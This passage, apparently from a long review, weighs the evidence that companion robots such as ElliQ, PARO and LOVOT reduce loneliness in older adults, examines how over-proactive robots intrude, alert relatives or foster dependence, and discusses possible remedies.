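The last column counts everyone who did not answer as not helped by ElliQ, which is surely too pessimistic. But these people had used the robot on fewer days than those who answered, so they were probably less satisfied on average.

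The 95% figure from New York comes from a different sample of 107 people, some of whom were also among the 173. ICAA says the New York pilot involved more than 800 people, so the sample was about 13% of participants, though some of the others may not have been eligible for the survey.

Three features of the survey probably made its results more favourable:

- It left out people who had used ElliQ for less than 30 days, including any who had quickly sent it back.
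- ElliQ itself presented the questions. Someone who has grown fond of the robot may not like telling it that it hasn't helped.
- It asked people for their opinion of the robot's effect, instead of measuring their loneliness before and after.

The survey also had no comparison group. Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship*, says the study had "randomized controls", but Broadbent and colleagues' paper describes none. The confusion may have come from the company's blog post, which calls the people surveyed a "randomized group of users", but choosing whom to survey at random is different from randomly assigning who gets a robot.

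A randomized trial tested ElliQ with 54 older adults who lived alone in Toronto and San Francisco, according to PlainTrial's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness*, a copy of the official registry record. Baycrest, a Canadian centre for older people's health, sponsored the trial. The main outcome was loneliness, measured on the UCLA scale.

The trial began in March 2019, and the registry lists it as completed in July 2020, but no results appear to have been published in the six years since. In July 2024, the ElliQ paper's lead author, Elizabeth Broadbent, told Demaitre that a randomized trial would be the "next step" for the robot.

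No published evidence from a randomized trial shows that ElliQ, the commercial robot that comes closest to sensing, deciding and acting on emotion, reduces loneliness. The missing results do not prove that ElliQ failed, because the pandemic began during the trial and may have ruined the study. Lockdowns changed both how lonely people were and whether researchers could visit them.

### Smaller and less controlled studies

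*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes another study of people living alone, in which researchers assigned 30 older people to an AI care robot and 30 to a control group for two months. Loneliness, social isolation and depression all improved significantly more with the robot. In interviews, participants credited its company and said it had helped restore their routines. The review does not report whether assignment was random or whether the robot sensed emotion.

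The same review describes less conclusive studies of two robots. Fifteen older people became less lonely after repeated sessions with LOVOT, which senses touch and faces and approaches people, but the study had no comparison group. Some groups of people with a Hyodol doll, which starts conversations, also had lower loneliness scores, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The next section describes a separate trial that compared active and passive modes of LOVOT.

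Many of the larger home studies had no comparison group, so they can't show what would have happened without the robot. Two examples listed in *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) are a South Korean study in which 186 people had a talking companion robot at home for 12 weeks, and an American study of animatronic pets with 168 people in its larger sample.

*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, a review by Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), includes eight studies with comparison groups, only one of which took place in people's own homes. That study compared 32 South Koreans who had sessions with a robot called PIO with 33 who did not, over six weeks. The robot delivered a programme of mental exercises, so even a clear benefit might have come from the exercises rather than the robot. Satake, Costello and colleagues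 also point out that the people in PIO's group were notably well educated, which could have affected the comparison.

One study fits the idea that people benefit from having something to care for. The review *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* describes a parrot-shaped robot that hatched from an egg and grew into an adult. Afterwards, loneliness scores differed significantly between people who had interacted with the parrot and a control group. The design relied on the parrot seeming to need care, and the review does not mention emotion sensing.

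### Trials in care homes

Murayama and Takase identify three earlier randomized trials that measured loneliness in care facilities. The table combines their descriptions with details from Meier, from Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, and from *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026).

| Robot | Participants | Length | Comparison | Loneliness |
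|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBO, a robot dog | 13 with the robot and 13 without, in US nursing homes | 8 weeks | Control group; the study also tested living dogs | Fell |
| PARO, the robot seal | 40 in a New Zealand rest home and hospital | 12 weeks | Standard activities | Fell by 4.2 points with PARO, rose by 2.2 without |
| Pepper, a talking humanoid | 33 in care homes, mainly in the UK | 2 weeks | Control group | No significant change |

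None of these trials tested emotion sensing. AIBO acted like a pet, PARO mostly responded to touch and sound, and the Pepper trial tested whether a robot could adapt to residents' cultural backgrounds.

The PARO result may be weaker than it looks because the two groups had quite different loneliness scores at the start. Residents with PARO averaged 36.4 points and those without averaged 31.7. At the end, the PARO group averaged 32.2 and the other group 33.9, a difference of only 1.7 points. With 17 people analysed in each group, chance could easily have put lonelier people in the PARO group. Their scores might then have fallen partly through regression to the mean.

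Pepper's null result is not strong evidence against robots either. Two weeks is short, and the trial had so few participants that it could have missed a benefit as large as the one in Tokyo.

MedPath's *Humanoid Robot Intervention vs Treatment as Usual For Loneliness* lists a trial that would have given 74 lonely care-home residents two sessions a week with a humanoid called Grace, but the sponsor withdrew the trial before it began. Cost is one obstacle to larger studies. Broadbent told Demaitre that a PARO costs about $3,000 to $5,000, and that academics usually can't afford to give robots to 200 people.

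### Effect sizes and prediction intervals

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies. Because the studies use different loneliness scales, reviewers first convert each result into an effect size, usually by dividing the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, as in the previous section.

In the Tokyo trial, the difference was 3.1 points and the standard deviation of the starting scores was about 11, so the effect size was about 0.28 (3.1 / 11). If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average person with a robot is less lonely than about 61% of people without one.

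Reviewers can also divide by how much people's *changes* in score varied, which was only about 5.6 points in Tokyo, giving an effect size of about 0.55. The same trial can therefore appear to have a small or medium effect, depending on which measure of variation reviewers use.

After converting the results, reviewers calculate an average effect and a confidence interval, which shows how uncertain that average is. A care provider also needs to know how much the effect varies from place to place. A 95% prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect in a new, similar setting would probably fall.

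Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found an average effect of −0.59, where a negative number means less loneliness. Their confidence interval runs from −0.92 to −0.26, so the average benefit looks fairly secure. They do not give a prediction interval, but their figures allow a rough calculation:

1. The variance of the true effect between studies is 0.236.
2. The standard error of the average is 0.153, and its square is about 0.023.
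3. The sum of these is 0.259, and its square root is about 0.51.
4. Multiplying 0.51 by about 2.1, the usual factor for this number of studies, gives about 1.1.

The prediction interval is therefore −0.59 ± 1.1, or roughly −1.7 to +0.5. A new programme might greatly reduce loneliness, do nothing or make people lonelier. On these figures, the true effect would be an increase in loneliness in about one setting in eight.

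That last estimate is probably too pessimistic. The calculation assumes that effects spread evenly on both sides of the average, so a few very favourable studies stretch the interval towards harm as well as benefit. The interval can therefore include harm, meaning that the calculation doesn't rule it out, even if no study has observed any.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Some reviews recommend robots for loneliness, and others find no reliable benefit. One favourable review, *The Effect of Social Robots on Depression and Loneliness for Older Residents* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2024), covered eight randomized trials in long-term care and found large effects on both outcomes. The table shows what the reviews measured.

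| Review | Evidence on loneliness | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yen and colleagues | Randomized trials in long-term care | "Large" reduction | Not given in the summary |
| Mehrabi and Ghezelbash | 19 studies, 8 with comparison groups | −0.59 | −0.92 to −0.26 |
| Satake and colleagues | 10 studies, before and after only | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Gou and colleagues | 3 randomized trials | −0.67 | −2.57 to 1.23 |
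| Meier | 7 randomized trials, 1 with a robot | −0.21 | −0.59 to 0.17 |

Gou and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support a significant effect on loneliness, although their average effect is slightly larger than the one Mehrabi and Ghezelbash call robust. The conclusions differ because Gou and colleagues' average is less certain. They accepted only randomized trials, and just three measured loneliness: the Pepper trial, a trial of weekly PARO group sessions with 118 people in Taiwan, and an American trial of a voice assistant with 50 people. With so few trials and such different results, the average is very imprecise, and they rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

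Mehrabi and Ghezelbash got a narrower interval by including many more studies, but 11 of their 19 had no comparison group. They also counted voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa as robots. All of Satake and colleagues' figures are before-and-after changes, so they could include regression to the mean and other changes unrelated to the technology.

Surprisingly, the studies with comparison groups in Mehrabi and Ghezelbash's review had a larger average effect (−0.88) than those without (−0.40). Mehrabi and Ghezelbash suggest that more rigorous studies are better at detecting the benefit. But seven of the eight controlled studies took place in institutions, where effects were larger, so the setting may explain the difference. One of those seven studies, which tested a robotic cat with 36 patients in a Turkish hospital, had a far larger effect than the studies in people's homes. The average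 result from these institutions is not a reliable estimate of the benefit to an older person who lives alone.

Unpublished studies could also inflate the averages. When researchers publish small studies only if the results are good, small studies look more favourable than large ones. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found this pattern, but argue that it may exist because robots are unlikely to make people much lonelier. This only partly answers the concern, because small trials are imprecise and even a mildly helpful robot should sometimes appear harmful by chance. If such results are scarce, some may be unpublished. The results of the ElliQ trial may be unpublished too.

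Meier's review covers technology in general, including online self-help courses, a therapy chatbot, video calls and online groups, and its participants included teenagers and young adults. Its only robot trial is the New Zealand study of PARO. The review's prediction interval runs from −1.14 to 0.63, which includes a moderate increase in loneliness, but it is weak evidence about robots. The PARO trial had the largest benefit of the seven trials, and none of them found a meaningful increase in loneliness.

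Meier's figures also seem to contain a mistake. In one trial, teenagers' loneliness fell by 8.5 points with an online programme and by 1.0 without it, but the review lists the effect as exactly zero. Dividing the 7.5-point difference by the standard deviation would give an effect of about −0.7. If the listed figure is wrong, the average benefit of these technologies is probably larger than the review reports.

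*Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reviewed 34 randomized trials of robots, with 2,476 participants, including children. The review examined seven kinds of outcome, such as depression, agitation and quality of life, but not loneliness. It rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for six outcomes and low for one. All seven prediction intervals included the possibility of no effect.

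The only statistically significant average was an improvement in neuropsychiatric symptoms such as those that accompany dementia. When the reviewers recalculated it six times, leaving out a different trial each time, five of the results were not significant. The review gives good reason to doubt broad claims that robots improve health, but it cannot settle whether robots ease loneliness.

The reviews offer little evidence about what makes a robot effective. Satake and colleagues found a larger average improvement with robots (0.48) than with chatbots, voice assistants and on-screen characters (0.27), but the confidence intervals overlap. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no significant difference between robot pets, humanoids and voice assistants. Neither review compared emotion-sensing robots with other robots.

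The studies are also older than the products now on sale. Satake and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2024, and only one of the 17 they included used a large language model. Newer robots can converse much better, which might make them more effective, but the average result for older robots is not evidence that they are.

### Robots compared with programmes run by people

The Tokyo trial's effect of about 0.28 is smaller than the average for many programmes run by people. The loneliness programmes described in the previous section averaged 0.50 across 122 randomized trials, and Masi and colleagues found an average of 0.60 for programmes that correct distorted thoughts. Social support, the category closest to a companion robot, averaged 0.16 in their review.

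These comparisons are rough because the trials involved different people and comparison groups. The Tokyo trial also counts only partly as a robot trial, since people wrote the conversational replies. It may be closer to a telephone befriending service than to an automated companion.

An Israeli trial in Meier's review tested human-led support over a similar period. Some older adults joined guided group sessions over Zoom that used cognitive behavioural techniques, while others stayed on a waiting list. After three and a half weeks, loneliness on a three-question scale had fallen by 0.6 points in the Zoom group and risen by 0.3 in the waiting-list group. The difference between these changes was a little under 0.5 standard deviations of the starting scores, but the estimate is imprecise because only 18 people were on the waiting list.

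A programme's content seems to matter, as well as who delivers it. Meier cites research in which telephone sessions teaching mindfulness or helping people plan rewarding activities reduced loneliness more than befriending calls did. This is consistent with the trial of behavioural activation in the previous section, but a robot that guides its owner through planned activities would still need its own trial.

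None of the robot trials above compared a robot with a befriending call or a therapist. Broadbent suggested to Demaitre that half the people in a future ElliQ trial should have the robot and half "something else". Comparing ElliQ with a waiting list would show whether it is better than nothing. A trial against weekly calls from a trained volunteer would be more useful to a public agency that could spend the same money on those calls.

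## What happens when a robot steps in too often or too far

A robot can make its owner less lonely and still irritate her several times a day. It can also cause more serious problems, for example by wrongly telling her daughter that her mother is ill. Over-proactive intervention means unrequested action that is too frequent, badly timed, too intimate or too consequential for the information the robot has.

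### Five ways to overstep

Some robots speak too often. *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot* (Saslow, 2026) describes the first days that Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old widow on the coast of Washington State, spent with ElliQ, which spoke to her unprompted every few hours. She said "Not now" when it suggested a game, and she also turned down its offer of a joke. Repetition is more tiresome when a technical fault causes it. In *Development of dialogue system architecture toward co-creating social intelligence*, 12 older people each talked to a small humanoid for about five minutes over tea and a snack. Some became fed up because the speech recogniser failed and the robot kept asking the same questions.

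A harmless remark can also come at a bad moment. In *When Should Robots Intervene?*, Hriscu, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked 32 adults to play a nurse collecting food, drinks and pills for a patient in a mock hospital storeroom. One version of their robot offered help whenever the person turned or changed position, because it treated any such movement as a sign that they might need it. The 28 older Swedish speakers in the workshops for *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* wanted a robot to start conversations when they were alone, but mostly to listen when they had company.

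Other remarks are too personal. Saslow reports that Dor Skuler, ElliQ's co-founder, told investors the robot does better than asking how someone slept. In his example, it mentions the stomach ache that kept a user awake while she was worrying about her friend Sam. Some users would find that thoughtful, but it could embarrass almost anyone if Sam were in the room. Where the robot got its information matters too. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) spoke to a woman who was happy for a robot to use what she had told it, but thought she would be irritated if it knew her address without being told.

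A robot can be patronising even when its advice is good. In Hriscu and colleagues' experiment, the more insistent robot could tell participants who spoke without facing it that it would appreciate being looked at during a conversation. Older people have complained that robots which take the initiative are rude, invasive or a threat to independence, according to *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots*, which cites Deutsch, Erel and colleagues' *Home robotic devices for older adults* and Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues' *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company*. Aged Care Insite reports that some of the people Coghlan and colleagues interviewed feared a robot would take control of their lives.

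The last failure is an action whose consequences are out of proportion to the information behind it. ElliQ's maker says the robot can ask about a trip to the market and use the answers to score how well someone manages everyday tasks. Oitzman and Demaitre report that the company can share this score with Medicaid or a long-term care provider. A user who thinks she is just chatting about her shopping is then also being assessed, and the result could affect what care she is offered. The company says it shares data only with the user's permission, but she would have to understand the assessment to give that permission properly.

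These failures need different remedies. Twenty polite greetings may be too many, while a single message to a daughter may be one too many.

### How people react

Annoyance is the mildest reaction, and the easiest to notice because people complain. Unprompted speech also reminds people that a device is listening. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) cites research in which people worried more about privacy when a smart speaker spoke unprompted.

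Someone who feels that others are taking away her freedom to choose may do the opposite of what they want, a response psychologists call reactance. For example, a woman about to drink a glass of water might leave it on the table because the robot told her to drink it. Participants who disliked the insistent robot in Hriscu and colleagues' experiment said it was overbearing and undermined their sense of competence.

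But a robot may provoke less resistance than a relative. For *A Social Robot in Home Care* (2025), Zhao, Leung and colleagues put a 30 cm talking robot called KaKa in the homes of 30 people in Hong Kong, aged 51 to 88, for six weeks. A 69-year-old man said that people like him might not listen to reminders from family but were more willing to follow KaKa's. A reminder may feel more like criticism when it comes from a daughter than from a machine.

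If most prompts are useless, people may start to ignore them all, including the one about heart medicine. Hospital staff have this problem with monitors that sound too often. Researchers usually count how often people use a home robot, not what share of its prompts they ignore, so it is unclear how common the problem is in homes. The participant with Down syndrome described earlier followed nearly all of a voice assistant's prompts, but those came only a few times a day and concerned routine tasks.

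Others use the robot less over time or stop using it. In the Hong Kong study, 21 of the 30 participants talked to KaKa about 13 times a day in the first week and 3.5 times in the sixth. Little in the interviews suggests that intrusion caused this. One woman lost patience because the robot did not understand her questions, and nine people needed technical help, which took 18 home visits and 32 phone calls. The novelty may also have worn off. Volunteers reminded participants every week to use the robot, so use might have fallen further without the reminders.

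There are few good figures on how many people stop using these robots. Intuition Robotics told Oitzman and Demaitre that more than 90% of people using ElliQ as a wellness coach stayed with it for the first month, but that figure doesn't cover those who stopped later. In *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot*, one participant said that the robot's replies were sometimes slow or irrelevant, but that it kept them company. People seem to tolerate many such faults in a robot they like.

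Users may also let the robot decide for them instead of resisting it. According to Intuition Robotics' own code of ethics, reproduced by Berlinger and colleagues, users often trust and follow the robot's unprompted recommendations. This may be fine when the robot suggests a glass of water. But someone who follows every suggestion about when to eat, rest and ring her family may lose the habit of deciding for herself, and her data would look the same as a satisfied customer's.

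### Experiments on stepping in

Hriscu and colleagues' experiment shows that people can find a robot intrusive and still prefer it. Each participant worked with an insistent robot and a restrained one, in random order. The insistent robot followed people around and kept offering help. The restrained one stayed back, answered whenever someone spoke to it, and offered help only when the person turned towards it or reached a difficult part of the task.

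Participants rated the insistent robot's intrusiveness 2.88 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the restrained robot's 1.91, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet 14 people preferred the insistent robot, 15 preferred the restrained one, and 3 had no preference. Those who chose the insistent robot acknowledged it was more intrusive but valued its company in an unfamiliar place. Some people felt less supported and more isolated with the restrained robot.

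The two versions spoke about equally often, 28 and 26 times per session on average, so the difference in intrusiveness probably came mainly from the robot following people and insisting. Limiting the number of prompts would not fix those behaviors. The participants were 31 years old on average and spent only five or six minutes with each version. An 84-year-old at home has less need of a guide and would spend much longer with the robot, giving her more time to become annoyed with it.

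People's reactions to a proactive robot also seem to depend on their experience with robots. In the escape-room experiment *When May I Help You?*, people who were new to robots felt less discomfort with the proactive robot than with the reactive one, and rated it as more competent. People with experience of robots rated the proactive one as less intelligent, and by one statistical test they also felt more discomfort with it. Only eight of the newcomers had the proactive robot, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, a robot could take more initiative in the first weeks, while its owner learns what it can do, and less after that.

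Worrell, by contrast, grew more attached to her robot over time. At first she corrected the firefighters who called ElliQ "her", but she later told her yoga group that she lived with "my robot". When a storm cut off her power, her biggest concern was for ElliQ. If the robot had backed off for good after her first few refusals, it might never have become company for her. Although those refusals were good evidence of how she felt that week, they didn't reliably predict how she would feel a year later.

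### What older people ask for

People who have tried a conversational robot tend to ask for control over it. In a study reported in *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026), 17 older people in London tried a robot in focus groups. In Osaka, eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment (a decline in memory or thinking less severe than dementia) had the robot at home for a week and then gave interviews. The researchers also kept records of the conversations at home.

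Participants in both countries thought such a robot could support lonely people, but only if it conversed smoothly and the user stayed in charge. They were concerned about slow replies, poor turn-taking and whether they could control the robot at home. They also found its conversation limited in depth and worried that it might replace human contact. The researchers recommend letting users adjust the level of control. They studied whether people would accept the robot, not whether it reduced loneliness, and a week was too short to find out how irritating the robot would become with longer use.

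A robot that replies slowly may also seem more intrusive than its designers intended. If it takes several seconds to respond, the person may have started speaking again or moved on to something else, so the reply interrupts them.

Zhong and Schmiedel studied a nursing home where staff planned to have a robot fetch residents for therapy. They interviewed or held group discussions with 23 people (five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders). One resident thought the robot could knock and come in, but another insisted that it should not enter without permission. One resident did not want to deal with it every day. Most residents wanted it to detect whether they felt like talking.

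The groups also disagreed about what the robot should do when a resident refuses something, such as going to therapy. Caregivers, therapists and relatives wanted the robot to try to persuade her before accepting her refusal, but the residents did not ask for this. All the groups agreed that her decision should stand in the end. One therapist explained that staff try at least twice, and that the skill is in noticing whether someone is still deciding or has made up her mind. The therapist doubted that a robot could recognise such nuances. Emotion recognition would help here if it were accurate enough, but a robot that mistook a firm refusal for hesitation would end up nagging the resident.

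The study took place in one institution, and only five of the participants were residents. They were discussing a robot that would escort them, not a companion robot for the home. Still, if five people in the same building want different things from a robot at the door, a single default setting is unlikely to suit everyone at home.

### Why a silent robot may go unused

Many lonely people like being approached. In the company survey described earlier, ElliQ's users ranked greetings and questions about themselves as the behaviours that gave them the most sense of company. A participant in the 18-month case series said they talked more because the robot greeted them casually. Another said its morning report of the date and weather created a rhythm for the day.

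People with memory problems may need the robot to speak first rather than wait for a command. In a home trial reported in *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline*, a relative described a woman who was confused about when to speak and could not make sense of the robot's changing eye colours. She started talking to it more after it began making remarks about the weather and the news. In Hong Kong, a 65-year-old man said the best thing about KaKa was that it reminded him about things such as his medicine without being asked.

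Neither of those robots needed to read emotions to do this. The Hong Kong team asked each participant beforehand about mealtimes, medicines and appointments, and set the reminders to match. Participants or their families could change the calendar later. KaKa gave about eight reminders a day, and people knew roughly when to expect them. This predictability may help make unprompted remarks acceptable.

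Other evidence suggests that many older people do not want this attention. When Yamamoto and colleagues surveyed people aged 70 or over who had just talked to a robot, most found it friendly but few wanted it to pay attention to them. People who choose to keep an ElliQ probably want conversation more than people who agree to meet a robot once in a laboratory, so both findings may be correct for the groups studied.

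### A trial that was to compare a quiet robot with an active one

A trial run from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and registered as NCT07102017 was to test initiative directly. An early version of its record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Well-being*, describes a plan to divide 60 residents of a care centre into three groups at random:

- A quiet group would have a LOVOT that stayed in one place, purred when someone touched it and moved its eyes a little when someone was near.
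- An active group would have a LOVOT that drove up to people, followed them, sought eye contact and answered voices with sounds.
- A third group would have no robot and would take part in activities led by staff, such as board games.

Residents would spend 20 to 30 minutes with the robot, five days a week for a month, and answer weekly questions about their well-being. According to Biotech Hunter's copy of the record, earlier research had mostly compared having a robot with having none. This design would have come much closer to isolating the effect of proactivity than the trials in the previous section. But the comparison robot was also muted and motionless, so if the active group had done better, the cause might have been the robot's movement and sounds rather than who started the interaction.

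The comparison then changed. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life* (2025) keeps the old description under a new title, but a later copy on Syfrah (2025) describes a different study under the same number. Older people at a community centre in Fuzhou would have 16 sessions with a LOVOT over eight weeks. In one group, participants would help personalise the robot, and staff would tell them it remembered them. A second group would have the same model with fixed settings and a neutral introduction, and a third would have visits from staff instead. The standard robot is still outgoing in this version, so the trial could show whether personalising a robot helps, but not whether having it approach people helps.

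The start date also changed, from August 2025 in Biotech Hunter's copy to 6 May 2025 in the later version, more than two months before anyone submitted the record. The protocol published by Chang and others gives the registration date as 16 November 2025, the day the sponsor submitted the revised version. Registries exist partly so that readers can tell whether researchers changed their question after seeing the data. Nothing in the record shows that this happened, but it gives no reason for the changes. The researchers may have dropped the first trial, run it separately or rewritten it before it began.

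The later version was due to finish in April 2026. None of these records includes results, and no results appear to have been published for either comparison, so it is still unknown whether an active LOVOT eases loneliness more than a quiet one.

### When the robot tells someone else

Alerting a relative or clinician is the most serious step most companion robots can take, because neither the robot nor its owner controls how that person responds. A worried son may drive for two hours, or start arguing that his mother should move into a care home.

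Skuler gave AARP an example of how such a message can help. A user repeatedly told ElliQ that she was not feeling well, and the robot asked if it could tell her contact person. She went to the emergency room, where she was found to have a urinary tract infection that had developed into sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Skuler concludes that ElliQ can save lives.

This is the company's account of one case, and it gives no figures for false alarms or illnesses the robot missed. The woman also told the robot that she felt ill, so no software had to infer it from her face or voice. The case therefore supports a robot that responds to complaints and asks before it acts, but it provides very little evidence about emotion recognition. If someone had been calling her every day, the result might have been the same.

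In 2024 Broadbent and colleagues wrote that the robot is a consumer device not intended to detect or diagnose medical conditions. Two years later the company described more ambitious monitoring. It told Oitzman and Demaitre that the mood and sleep tracking discussed earlier can send relatives and clinicians a "yellow light" warning. The company says this is not a diagnosis, but a relative who receives the warning may treat it as one.

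An example with invented numbers shows why asking the user first matters. Suppose 1,000 people have such a robot and two of them become seriously ill in one week. The software detects 80% of serious illnesses and raises false warnings about 2% of the people who are well. The table compares sending every warning straight to the family with asking the user first. The comparison assumes that asking clears up 90% of the false warnings, but that a quarter of the people who are ill refuse to let the robot tell anyone.

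| | Correct alerts per week | False alerts per week | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert the family at once | 1.6 | 20 | 7% |
| Ask the user first | 1.2 | 2 | 38% |

Asking the person first prevents about 18 false alarms a week but leaves one ill person unreported every two or three weeks. That is probably worth it for a vague warning about mood, but it is not worth it for a suspected stroke, as the threshold rule described earlier also suggests. Sepsis is harder to judge because it can make older people confused, so a dangerously ill woman may insist that she is fine.

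#### Suicidal thoughts

Someone who talks to a robot every evening may eventually tell it that she wants to die. ElliQ's scripted responses to a mental health crisis give the user approved resources. But Skuler told AARP that the robot does nothing without the user's permission. If the company applied that rule without exception, the robot would not alert anyone if a user said she was about to kill herself and refused help. Human therapists can usually break confidentiality in such an emergency.

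There are good reasons not to send an automatic alert whenever someone mentions death. Many people in their eighties say they have had a good life and are ready to go, with no intention of harming themselves. A false alarm could bring an ambulance or the police to the door at night. People might also stop confiding in the robot. One woman in the Hong Kong study said she could tell KaKa secrets she could not share with others, because it would not pass them on.

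One solution is for the user to agree, when the robot arrives, to a plan that names the few situations in which the robot will call someone even if she objects. The first call would go to a trained person who could speak to her before anyone rings the family. BOCCO emo's operators in the Tokyo trial were on duty around the clock, so such a service is possible, but it costs money. No published trial appears to have tested a plan like this with a companion robot.

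#### Users with dementia

Asking permission works only if the person understands the question. New York's ElliQ programme screens out people with Alzheimer's disease or other dementia, according to WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors*. But Dena Divelbiss, a 63-year-old widow with early-onset Alzheimer's disease, got an ElliQ through Maryland's commission on ageing, according to AARP. She may well understand every question it asks her now, but that ability is likely to decline while she has the robot.

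Someone with more advanced dementia might agree to an alert in the morning and be upset in the afternoon when her son rings about it. She might also be the least able to call for help. Many people would let safety override her wishes. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an international focus-group study by Draper and Sorell in which older people and carers put autonomy ahead of other values, except when safety was at risk.

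Even professionals disagree about where that exception begins. In research by Kim and colleagues, also described by Zhong and Schmiedel, medical staff and caregivers considered a robot that used images to detect falls in an older person's bathroom. If the person asked it to stop filming, the medical staff would have respected the request at once, but the caregivers thought they needed to keep observing to do their job.

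For someone with dementia, alerts are safer if they depend on events a relative can check, such as a front door open at three in the morning. A mood alert would often be wrong, because signs of dementia can look like sadness. The person could also choose, while she still understands the choice, what the robot may report later and to whom.

Care home staff want more than emergency alerts. The caregivers in Zhong and Schmiedel's study agreed that residents' conversations with the robot should be confidential, except for information about their physical and psychological condition. That exception could cover most of what a lonely person says. One resident saw confidentiality as the basis for trusting the robot, and the researchers warn that residents could come to feel that staff are watching them through it.

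### Which remedies have been tested

Most remedies for intrusion are easy to describe and have hardly been tested in homes.

| Remedy | What it mainly prevents | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable initiative | Too many prompts, or too few | Older people ask for it; no published home comparison |
| Quiet hours | Prompts during sleep, meals or visits | Reminders set to a person's routine worked in Hong Kong, without a comparison group |
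| Daily limit on prompts | Too many prompts | Tested on software agents, not on companion robots |
| Asking first | Unwanted approaches and alerts | Part of the restrained robot that people rated as less intrusive |
| Refusal that the robot remembers | Nagging | Tested with simulated households |
| Stronger evidence for graver steps | False alerts | Follows from the threshold rule; not tested in homes |

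An adjustable setting helps only if the right person adjusts it. A daughter who paid for the robot may turn its initiative up because she worries, while her mother would prefer it turned down. Many users will also never open the settings, so most people will live with the company's default. The robot could easily ask after a week whether it has been talking too much, though some owners might say no out of politeness.

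Quiet hours need no sensing, and an owner can fully understand them, but they are crude because a friend may visit outside them. They also need exceptions for emergencies and possibly for medicine reminders.

ElliQ's maker promises in its code of ethics to limit how many times a day the robot approaches its user. The version of the code that Berlinger and colleagues reproduce gives no number, and their paper analyses the company's documents without testing whether the limit works. The company's figures imply about 27 approaches a day, as calculated earlier, so any limit must be fairly generous for at least some users. If the company published the number, families and public agencies could judge the limit.

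Asking first has the best experimental support, though only in combination with other behaviors. The restrained robot in Hriscu and colleagues' experiment offered to come over if the person wanted, instead of approaching unasked. It also kept its distance and interrupted less, so it is unclear how much the asking contributed. The researchers recommend that robots get permission before they approach people. For a tabletop robot, the equivalent is a light or a small movement that its owner can ignore. ElliQ already uses such signals. Saslow reports that they are based on a score from 0 to 100 that estimates how likely someone is to respond.

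But people may respond to a robot without wanting it to approach them. Worrell, for example, responded to the offer of a joke with "No. But thank you". A robot that learns from responses should treat a polite refusal like this as a reason not to repeat the offer soon. Refusing should also be easy, with a short phrase that works the first time or a button for people whose speech the robot misunderstands.

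Deciding how long a refusal should last is harder. Worrell's refusals in the first few days did not mean she would never want a game. The robot could reasonably drop the subject for the rest of the day after one refusal, for several weeks after three, and permanently only if its owner says so. If she refuses alerts to her family, that refusal should stand until she changes it herself, except in emergencies for which she has agreed to alerts in advance.

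## Attachment, dependence and pretended feeling

Jan Worrell, the widow in Washington State, turned down ElliQ's first offers but gradually grew attached to it. *ElliQ After One Month*, a blog post, describes a quicker change. The blogger, whose husband died many years ago, had the robot on loan from its maker. Within a month, they were telling ElliQ things they had told only their closest friends, and had come to count the robot among those friends. The blogger writes that they are mystified about how this happened.

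### How attachment forms

The blogger's post explains much of the attachment to ElliQ. The robot wished the blogger a happy anniversary at the end of the first month, and it helps users record memoirs. When a robot brings up what its owner told it last week, she has a reason to tell it more, which gives it more to bring up later.

Saying good morning and good night to ElliQ every day also helped the blogger, who had had nobody to say either to since being widowed. ElliQ also displays affection. When the blogger asks for a hug, it tells them to put a hand on its "shoulder", moves its face forward and shows hearts on its screen.

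Some robots also seem to need their owners. One person who borrowed a LOVOT stayed in the living room at night so that it would not be lonely. The philosophers Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) argue in *In The Hands Of Machines* that designers face a dilemma, because friends and pets hold our interest partly by making demands we did not choose, while companies advertise robot pets as undemanding and owners can switch them off.

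None of this requires a robot to recognise emotions. Emotion sensing might strengthen attachment by helping the robot offer sympathy when its owner feels low and might otherwise have phoned a relative. No published study appears to have tested this in older people.

### When attachment becomes dependence

An owner can be attached to a robot without harm, as she can to a dog or a garden. Attachment becomes dependence when she can't comfortably do without the robot, or gives up things she values to keep using it. Signs might include distress when the robot is switched off, turning down visitors to be with it, and trying to use it less and failing. Hours of use are a poor measure of dependence, because a housebound man who chats to a robot for three hours a day may be giving up only television.

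Counts of interactions are even harder to interpret. In 2022, New York's Office for the Aging put typical use of ElliQ at about 20 interactions a day, according to an article by two University of Melbourne researchers. In 2026, ElliQ's maker put it at 45. The difference could reflect stronger attachment, more prompts from the robot or a different way of counting.

ElliQ awards points for many activities. The blogger writes that the points encouraged them to use the robot more often, and that they were disappointed with themselves after a week with only a few points. The disappointment is mild, but a company that wanted to avoid dependence would have little reason to score people on how much they use its product.

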